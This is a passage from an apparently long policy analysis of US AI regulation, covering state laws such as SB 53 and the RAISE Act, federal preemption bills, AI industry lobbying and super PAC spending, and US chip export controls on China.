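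That explanation looks weaker in hindsight, because exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and puts its main duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, is less demanding than the earlier bill. It makes large developers publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, but it doesn't require an outside audit or a means of shutting a model down.

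Lobbying could explain this sequence, since companies objected to strict duties and those duties were dropped, but other explanations fit too. Between the two bills, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended an approach based on transparency. Showing that the veto was regulatory capture would also require showing that the lost duties would have benefited the public, and in 2024 it was far from clear that anyone knew how to audit a model for catastrophic risk.

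New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. Developers must still report safety incidents within 72 hours.

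### Attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing most of their AI laws. Large technology companies favoured the moratorium, but state attorneys general and governors from both parties objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. House Republican leaders considered trying again that November through the annual defence bill, with President Trump's public support (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). Opponents in Congress wrote to the leaders of both chambers (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025), and the attempt failed.

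Trump then acted alone, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, required the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override parts of laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied each time that neither a president nor an agency can cancel state law.

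EPIC may be right about the law, but legal threats can change state policy before a court rules on them. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, and both xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any ruling, the state replaced the Act with a weaker law based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits don't fully explain the change, because Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the original Act when signing it and the legislature had already postponed it once.

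Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made a more serious federal proposal in June 2026. Their draft Great American AI Act would have created duties on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and outside verification (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). In exchange, it would have restricted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). More than 200 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove that clause (Axios, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for the most advanced AI, but thought its sweeping preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

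Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The heaviest duties would fall on companies with revenue above $5 billion that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years, so the bill would hardly protect incumbents from start-ups in the way Stigler described. It would override state rules for AI developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets.

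| Measure | Outside checks | Power to stop a model | Largest ordinary fine | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Yearly audit | Ban on unreasonably risky releases | A share of the cost of training | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | None | None | $1 million per violation | Signed, September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act, as signed | None | None | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | Signed, December 2025 |
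| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Yearly audit, plus continuous assessment of the largest developers | Commerce secretary may suspend a model | $1 million per violation per day | In committee |

The federal bill is stricter than the California and New York laws it would displace, and of the measures discussed here, it would help American negotiators most. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a model on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, so the United States could carry out a promise to another government to suspend such models. Licensed auditors with access to unredacted records could supply evidence that a company had complied.

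The remaining dispute is over whether a federal law should set the maximum or the minimum that states can require of companies. If Congress required companies to report incidents within ten days and made that the maximum, New York could no longer demand reports within 72 hours. A federal minimum would leave New York's deadline in place and override only weaker ones, such as a thirty-day deadline. On 19 November Trahan endorsed a minimum, or "floor preemption". Companies that want one set of rules for the whole country would benefit much less from that, because each state could still add its own requirements.

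Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November (Franzen, 2026). The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the old Congress ends in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Axios expected a Democratic House to start from the party's own framework. Smith (2026) thinks the result could bring a federal standard and closer ties to Europe, but not an end to the patchwork of state laws. Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes.

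The White House has also changed its position. Bullock dates the shift to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defence. Officials who had dismissed national security risks from AI for months began to take them seriously. If Bullock is right, a demonstration of danger persuaded officials after years of argument had failed to, much as Chesterman's comparison with Hiroshima would lead us to expect.

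### What lobbying money buys

Companies that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. Meta reported $5.9 million for the third quarter of 2026, the most of any Big Tech firm (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). At that rate it would spend almost $24 million in a year, more than twice what it declares in Brussels. The specialist AI developers started much lower. OpenAI reported $260,000 for 2023 and $1.76 million for 2024, while Anthropic went from $280,000 to $720,000. As in Brussels, these totals cover much more than AI safety rules. Nvidia's lobbying, for example, is largely about chip exports.

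The number of people lobbying on AI grew before the fight over preemption. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which it rose 120 per cent between 2022 and 2023, with industry hiring 85 per cent of the lobbyists. To find out what this activity did, they held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Experts named agenda-setting (influencing which problems officials think about) in 15 of the interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and industry's influence over academic research in 10.

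Most of the experts nevertheless did not think that industry had captured American AI policy, but they worried that it might. The interviewers showed them a table of possible mechanisms before asking which ones mattered, and this may have encouraged them to name more. Nobody in the sample worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The experts also proposed 14 different goals for AI regulation. If specialists disagree that much about what the public interest requires, it will be hard to prove that a policy goes against it. The interviews are also dated, since they took place before the veto of SB 1047 and before AI companies and their investors began spending heavily on elections.

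Companies might also overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else has the staff to answer, a mechanism that is easier to test with documents. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for this in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal dockets, the files in which agencies collect responses to a proposed rule or a request for information. They excluded very short attachments and mass campaigns, used a language model to extract each comment's citations, and compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

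Businesses supplied less evidence than every group except individuals. The study estimates that a business comment of typical length contains about 4 citations. A civil society organisation's comment of the same length contains 2.3 times as many, or about 9, and a university's contains nearly 10. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Companies were no more likely than others to cite their own work, but 64 per cent of their self-citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review.

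Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies can capture regulators through the information in their comments alone. The finding is convincing but limited. Trade associations, which speak for companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so firms may leave the legal work to them. A company with access to officials may also not need to cite sources in its comments. Citation counts don't measure private meetings or whether anyone in the agency changed their mind. Tran and colleagues also discuss earlier research on 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

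### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Two networks of super PACs have fought over AI. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million and wants light regulation under a single national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also large donors (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The Brockmans gave as individuals, so the network is linked to OpenAI but is not part of it. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial funding from Anthropic itself.

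The side that wants regulation spent more on the elections. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $72.3 million on campaigns up to 6 November, of which $44.4 million came from groups favouring safeguards or tighter control and $27.9 million from groups favouring light rules. Olson's theory would not have predicted this, because it holds that supporters of a rule with scattered benefits tend not to organise. Anthropic and some rich donors solved that problem by paying for much of the campaign. Anthropic may have commercial reasons to want rules that its competitors dislike, but it would probably also face the heaviest duties under the FRONTIER Act.

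Campaign totals may also understate what Leading the Future did, as the network still had just over $20 million of its original fund when the election ended. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites an investigation by The Intercept, which found that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

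The largest fight was over a seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly and co-author of the RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for the 12th congressional district, where the Democratic nominee is almost certain to win in November. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million in support. The Intercept puts the two networks' combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42 per cent of what they spent on primaries nationwide.

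Bores came second in June, although nearly twice as much AI money was spent supporting him as opposing him. Leading the Future spent $8.1 million to defeat him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety and wants to regulate AI. Without polling from before and after the advertisements, nobody can say how many votes either network moved.

The campaign against Bores may have been meant to deter other legislators rather than to change one seat. A state legislator in Ohio or Texas who was thinking of sponsoring a similar bill would have noticed what happened to him. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, makes this point about the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs, whose leverage depends on lawmakers being afraid of them. If lawmakers believe the threat, a network can maintain it without spending much, because it only has to carry it out occasionally.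 The threat is less impressive if lawmakers calculate that the $20 million Leading the Future has left would pay for two more campaigns on the scale of the one against Bores. Bores himself thought the spending had mainly drawn attention to AI as an issue.

### What the midterms can show

The industry's candidates did badly in the general election. Leading the Future's network spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, but she lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". By October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was already saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

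These defeats are weaker evidence than they look. Democrats had a very good year, and most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. Public First spent $960,000 in a primary on an Alabama Republican who also later lost. In the twelve competitive races that news organisations had called by the next morning, White counts nine defeats and $74.7 million spent on the losing side, but more than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money in one Senate race in Ohio. The Intercept found that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The rest went to primaries and to safe seats, where money may win some gratitude but can't change who is elected.

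Groups that campaigned for tighter control had a better record. According to Gage, all eleven candidates opposed by two of them, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, lost. Such groups can also choose races they expect their side to win. Voters' views on data centres are clearer because they voted on the issue directly, rejecting the industry's position in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger over data centres helped shape key congressional races. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, are more cautious, even though they write for a group that favours regulation. They cite a poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more said the same of corruption and the cost of living. Someone who votes against a data centre because of electricity bills may have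 no view on safety audits, let alone a treaty.

### The argument that China will win

Technology executives were warning Congress about China well before ChatGPT was released. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that American companies needed room to innovate in areas such as facial recognition or they would fall behind Chinese competitors. Between 2019 and 2021 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired a national commission on AI that cited competition with China to argue for more public spending on research. In 2023 Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk from AI was that China would dominate it and the West would not.

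By 2025 the warning had become an argument against state laws. In March, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from these laws, arguing in part that they could weaken America's lead over China. Trump's December order likewise described a race against adversaries and called state regulation an obstacle to winning it. According to Gage, Leading the Future holds that regulation helps China.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines how such ideas reach legislators, using a thematic analysis of six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach finds that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and that participants used stories about AI's past and future to support some kinds of regulation and make others seem impractical or even anti-American.

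This fits the emphasis on agenda-setting in Wei and colleagues' interviews, but it can't establish that senators changed their minds because of what they heard. Nor did all industry witnesses argue for weak rules. At the first hearing, in May 2023, Altman proposed a government agency to license the most capable models, and at the last, former insiders criticised the companies. Two years after proposing licences, Altman said at a Senate hearing with "Winning the AI Race" in its title that requiring companies to get government approval before a release would be disastrous. The later position suited both OpenAI and a new administration that wanted less regulation.

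The argument joins the two obstacles because it lets a company present its own costs as a national loss. Suppose legislators expect payoffs of 4 for the United States and 5 for China under a safety rule, and 3.5 and 3 without one. In Grieco's formula, where k is the weight on the gap between the two countries' payoffs, the rule is worth 4 − k and having no rule is worth 3.5 + 0.5k. If k is 0.2, legislators prefer the rule by 3.8 to 3.6. If lobbying raises k to 0.5, they reject it by 3.75 to 3.5.

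A company could get the same result without changing k by exaggerating how much the rule would help China. If China's payoff under the rule were really 4, the rule would be the better choice for any k below 1. The debate should therefore be about the size of China's advantage, which is partly a question of fact. Companies could answer it with records of what a rule cost them and how long it delayed their models. They can now look for this evidence under California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026.

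Rules like SB 53 probably do little damage. Suppose audits and paperwork under the FRONTIER Act cost a company $50 million a year. A developer in the top tier has spent at least $10 billion over three years, so compliance would add at most 1.5 per cent to its spending. China also regulates its own developers. Since 2023 it has made companies submit many public chatbots to a security assessment and register them, though its officials worry more about political content than catastrophic accidents.

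The argument that regulation would erode the American lead over China could well be correct for stricter rules. Under the FRONTIER Act, a final emergency order could suspend a model for 90 days, and the government could renew the order. An American developer with a six-month lead over its Chinese rivals would lose half of it in 90 days if they kept working at the same pace. A lead of a few months might matter a great deal if AI turned out to be decisive in a war.

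Many officials who cite rivalry with China are sincere. Washington has restricted sales of advanced chips to China over Nvidia's objections, which suggests that officials' concern about the rivalry doesn't come only from companies. But fear of China does not by itself lead to opposition to safety rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for tighter chip controls on China, while the company has endorsed SB 53 and spent money supporting candidates who favour regulation. Anthropic and Leading the Future disagree mostly about how much safety rules would slow American companies down and how dangerous the models would be without those rules.

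The argument also does not by itself support the conclusion its supporters usually draw. If the problem with an American rule is that China would not have to follow it, a rule binding both countries would solve that, provided each could check on the other. Fear of losing a race is a reason not to slow down alone, but it can equally be a reason to negotiate. American negotiators would then need powers over American companies that Congress has not yet given them.

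## Chip export controls and the companies that lobby over them

American officials have little legal power over AI models, but they can decide which foreigners may buy the chips that train them. They do this through export controls, which are laws that forbid selling listed goods or technology abroad, or require a licence to do so. Since October 2022 the United States has used these laws to limit China's compute. Companies cited foreign rivals as a reason for weaker rules in Brussels and in the fight over state laws. The United States adopted the chip rules because of its rivalry with China, however, and Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, has lobbied for permission to sell more chips there.

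### Who controls each step

Nvidia, AMD and Google design most of the world's advanced AI chips in the United States, using software mainly from two other American companies, Synopsys and Cadence. None of the three designers owns a factory that makes these chips.

A factory prints the design onto silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that can use it. The Dutch government has never let ASML send one to China. Chinese factories use older machines that use light of a longer wavelength, so they have to expose the same layer several times, which takes longer and ruins more chips.

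TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all leading AI chips. These chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of this memory. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro build the processors and memory into servers. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft run many of those servers in data centres and rent out the computing power.

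Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told congressional investigators in December 2026 that the company usually knows who buys from the server makers but may not know those buyers' customers, according to AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026). Nvidia also does not know the location of every controlled chip it has shipped overseas.

With so few suppliers, inspectors could estimate how much advanced compute exists from the records of one chip manufacturer and three memory makers. They couldn't track software this way because anyone can copy it. A government with power over the same suppliers can also cut off a rival. The United States claims authority over many foreign-made chips because their makers use American software or tools, so its rules apply to TSMC in Taiwan. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call this kind of pressure weaponised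 interdependence.

### American controls, 2022–2026

The first rule, in October 2022, required a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both limits. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, so Nvidia could sell it without a licence. The rule also restricted equipment for making advanced chips, and Japan and the Netherlands adopted similar equipment restrictions in 2023.

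In October 2023 the Commerce Department closed this gap by dropping the limit on data exchange and relying on processing performance, which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which one of the new limits began.

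A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world. Its AI Diffusion rule gave 18 allies and partners nearly unrestricted access to chips, continued to block China's access, and capped what most other countries could buy. Nvidia opposed the rule, while Anthropic supported it and asked for parts of it to be stricter. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

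President Trump's policy on sales to China then changed several times, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*. The administration banned the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again a few months later. In December it said it would allow sales of the H200, which scores more than six times as high as the H20 on the official measure. Under a January 2026 rule, officials would review licence applications for such chips case by case rather than refuse them by default. The rule capped sales to China at half of each chip's American sales and required exporters to certify that their customers screened out the Chinese military. The US Treasury was to receive 25 per cent.

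The administration tightened the controls again just before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that November. The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, wherever the data centre is. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the planned meeting.

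The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before such meetings, so the rule may have been a bargaining move. The Commerce Department also needed to answer reports that it had ignored smuggling. The administration was divided as well. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) cites a CNN report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick earlier that month. The official announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which is odd because the bureau is part of the Commerce Department and the regulation is its own.

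### China's countermeasures

China also has a chokepoint, because it refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and some chipmaking equipment. In April 2025 it responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of them, and some foreign carmakers had to stop production lines. When Washington allowed H20 sales to China again that July, Lutnick linked the decision to a deal on rare earths. Nvidia had lobbied for the same outcome, so it is unclear from the reversal alone whether the lobbying or the rare earths deal mattered more.

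The two governments repeated the exchange on a larger scale that autumn. In September 2025 the United States expanded its restrictions to cover companies at least half-owned by firms on its blacklists. In October China announced far broader rare-earth controls, with special scrutiny of uses in advanced chips. Each government then suspended its measure for a year. The United States has since extended its suspension to 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).

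Beijing has also discouraged purchases of chips that Washington was willing to sell. It told Chinese companies not to buy the H20, citing security, and told them to pause their H200 orders after Trump approved that chip. Khawam thinks officials were more likely protecting Chinese chipmakers and holding out for better American chips. Beijing later gave some large companies conditional approval to import American chips, reportedly requiring them to buy Chinese chips as well.

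In October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own on AI. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a national list, forbidding exports of some and restricting others. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the forbidden items include core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that the draft does not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a programming interface.

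Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* presents the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country. That is hard to disprove, since the list also covers solar panels and biomedicine, but the revision gives Beijing something new to bargain with. After the American rule in November, China promised "necessary measures" in response, according to Stan's *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (2026).

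### What Nvidia and its opponents wanted

Nvidia wants to sell chips below the most advanced level to China, and it has opposed most attempts by Congress to block such sales. In the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), its chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee that "America must win the global AI competition" and that the world's AI should run on American technology. David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, similarly argued that refusing to sell would hand the Chinese market to Huawei and other local chipmakers.

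This argument accepts that the United States and China are rivals but disputes that the rivalry justifies refusing to sell chips. Suppose a sale is worth 2 to the United States and 5 to China. In Grieco's formula, the United States values the sale at 2 − 3k, where k is the weight it gives to the gap between the two gains. If China would otherwise go without, refusing is worth 0 and is the better choice when k is above 2/3. If Chinese companies would instead make their own chips and gain 3, refusing is worth −3k, and selling is better whatever k is. Nvidia can therefore appeal even to officials who care intensely about the rivalry, if they believe that China could soon make substitutes for the chips it can't buy.

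Nvidia also had a more obvious financial motive, since Khawam estimates that the Chinese market for future chips is worth tens of billions of dollars. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that Teter helped direct a campaign of nearly $10.5 million to protect the industry's sales to China, partly through the Semiconductor Industry Association. If $10 billion of sales brought $5 billion of profit, the campaign would pay for itself by raising the chance of those sales by about 0.2 percentage points.

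Teter's testimony is better evidence of influence than the spending. Teter said a Commerce Department under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, had asked for help negotiating the conditions of the H200 licences. Teter sent drafts to ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, collected their proposed edits and passed them to American officials. The Defense Department lists Tencent as a Chinese military company, so a company that the controls were partly meant to stop was commenting on their wording.

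This may still not have been capture. Officials needed to know which conditions the buyers could meet, and the buyers were the obvious people to ask. Comparing the drafts would show whether the conditions became weaker after the edits arrived, and whether the changes removed useful protections. Nvidia also lost on the fee, which Trump set at 25 per cent after Huang told him that rate would make the sales unviable.

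Other technology companies lobbied against Nvidia. Dario Amodei of Anthropic compared selling advanced chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) describes Amodei meeting Republican senators, and then the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, in February 2026. Microsoft backed a bill that would have put American buyers of Nvidia's chips ahead of Chinese ones. Both companies stood to benefit, because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Microsoft buys enormous numbers of chips, but they could still be right about China.

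According to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026), the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation also lobbied, giving Republicans on a House committee a fact sheet that rebutted arguments against another bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act. Around a dozen conservative influencers attacked that bill within two days. Their posts used similar wording, and two shared the same typo. Khawam reports that several of the accounts had links to a public relations firm, but nobody has shown who paid for the campaign, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection to it.

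### What Congress did

| Bill | Main effect | Fate by 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Chipmakers fill American orders before exporting advanced chips to China | Senate passed it; negotiators dropped it in December 2025 |
| Chip Security Act | Location checks on some exported chips | In the negotiated defence bill |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban on selling China the most advanced chips; Congress may block others | In the negotiated defence bill |
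| MATCH Act | Tighter limits on China's access to chipmaking equipment | In the negotiated defence bill |

Nvidia said the GAIN AI Act was unnecessary because the company already served American customers first, according to *Nvidia Opposes GAIN AI Act* by the news aggregator Particle.news. The Senate passed the measure in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but it was dropped in talks with the House. Khawam attributes this to lobbying by both the White House and Nvidia. The White House had its own reasons to want discretion, so Nvidia may have been lobbying an administration that already agreed with it.

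The AI OVERWATCH Act is stricter. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026 would require officials to refuse every licence to sell China chips more powerful than the H200. They could still license the H200 after giving Congress 30 days to object. The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2, despite opposition from Sacks and Nvidia. The power to object may be weak, because Congress would probably need enough votes to override a veto. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions under a similar law on arms sales, and none has blocked a sale.

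By July 2026 the Senate was preparing to add this bill, along with the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, to the next defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on the website of Senator Jim Banks, a sponsor. Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the two companies asked the administration to get the chip provisions removed or softened.

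Then, in November, news broke of Huang's past relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought large numbers of Nvidia's chips. American investigators suspected that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China and that the former executive had links to Chinese intelligence. Huang says he believed neither suspicion at the time and shared no confidential information. Lawmakers said the news made legislation more likely, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). The news can't be the whole explanation, because the three bills already had strong support in July, but it must have made lawmakers less receptive to Nvidia.

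The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill on 8 December. It includes all three chip bills, and Congress was on course to pass them within days, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in a bill that pays for the military (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026), so a veto looked unlikely. Nvidia's lobbying may therefore have delayed restrictions by a year rather than prevented them, though a year of H200 sales is worth a lot of money.

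### Computer exports in the 1990s

The United States had tried to keep powerful computers from rivals before, and manufacturers repeatedly won looser limits. The government measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. From 1995 it placed China, Russia, India and several dozen other countries in a group whose buyers needed a licence above these levels:

| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
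|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

IBM, Dell, Intel, Sun and other companies lobbied for these increases through the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. They argued that a limit makes no sense once buyers can get the same computing power elsewhere. Ordinary processors were improving fast, and engineers had learned to do a supercomputer's work with clusters of cheap computers. In 1999 Apple advertised its new desktop computer as so powerful that the government treated it as a weapon.

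Technology explains most of the rise. If computing power doubled every 18 months, a common rule of thumb, a limit of 7,000 in October 1995 would have needed to reach about 126,000 by January 2002 to keep up. The actual limit was about 50 percent higher than that, but supercomputers were improving faster than the rule of thumb.

The timing looks more political. The civilian limit less than doubled between 1995 and 1999, although advances in technology would have justified nearly a sixfold rise. One reason is that American companies had sold computers to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, and Congress responded in 1997 by requiring advance notice of many sales and checks after delivery. From 1999, the limit rose fifteenfold in two and a half years. Lobbying may well have sped up this correction, but some correction was coming anyway.

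The "foreign availability" argument was also weaker than it sounded. In 1998 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that American makers faced little foreign competition in these markets, and that Japan, the main alternative, had controls of its own. The stronger argument was that nobody could control parts that shops sold by the million.

Nvidia's argument about Huawei resembles the computer manufacturers' argument, but the facts support Nvidia's less well. In 1999, a cluster of ordinary computers could replace a supercomputer, whereas advanced AI chips still depend on a few factories, and China has no access to the best of them.

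### China's chip supply and the chances of an agreement

Chinese companies remain short of chips. Khawam cites an estimate that the January 2026 rule would let China buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200 chips, about twice what its own factories were expected to make that year. Alibaba's leading AI scientist put the chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI within five years at no more than 20 per cent, mainly because of the shortage. The November rule also suggests a shortage, since Chinese companies would have less reason to rent American chips in Malaysia if they had enough at home. Some Chinese companies use smuggled chips. In 2025 Nvidia mocked Anthropic's accounts of chip smuggling as "tall tales", but in December 2026 Huang told senators that computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China, as Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang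 hearing*.

The shortage may not last. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine. It had not yet made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for the first one. China was subsidising its chip industry years before the controls began in 2022, but the controls gave Chinese companies a much stronger reason to buy local products. Selling them more chips would not end China's effort to make its own. Wei Shaojun, a vice chairman of China's semiconductor association, said in January 2026 that the purpose of imports was "to catch up better".

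For now the shortage gives Washington something to offer in return for limits on AI. The exchanges over rare earths show that both governments will trade one control for another, though so far they have traded for minerals and market access. If the final AI OVERWATCH Act keeps the ban on the most advanced chips, the president could not offer them without Congress, and the American win-set, the range of deals that Washington could ratify, would shrink. People who oppose ever selling these chips would see that restriction as the purpose of the law.

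Controls could also provide ways to check compliance with an agreement. The simplest location check sends a coded message from a server to a chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, needs at least 30 milliseconds to answer a server there. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip can't be in Beijing. A smuggler could delay a reply but not speed it up, and would have to extract the chip's secret key to have another device answer in its place. The check shows where a chip is but not what it is computing, so verifying limits on training would require other evidence.

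Few chips transmit their location today. Nvidia's tracking system, Fleet Intelligence, covers just over 100,000 processors and is not suited to the generation that includes the H200. Teter knew of no checks inside China on whether authorised customers were using the H200s delivered there. The January rule's safeguards therefore depended largely on written promises.

The Chinese government has already treated location checks as a threat. In July 2025, while the Chip Security Act was before Congress, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained tracking functions or a "back door". Nvidia said it did not, and argued publicly against building such features into chips. Its lobbying opposed both a policy of rivalry and a tool that an agreement between the two countries might need. China's suspicion was reasonable, since American officials would be unlikely to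 accept Chinese chips in a Virginia data centre that reported to a server in Shanghai. Checks that both countries designed and applied to each other's data centres might be acceptable, but a system first used to enforce an embargo would make them harder to promote.

Export controls also make it harder for outsiders to know how much compute China has. If China bought 900,000 American chips in a year and made 450,000 of its own, sales records would account for two-thirds of its new supply. If it bought none, it would have less compute, which is the purpose of the controls, but inspectors would depend entirely on Chinese records to find out how much it had. The number of chips that sales records don't cover will rise as Chinese factories grow, and the concessions Washington can get for American chips will probably shrink.

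## Competing American and Chinese offers of AI infrastructure

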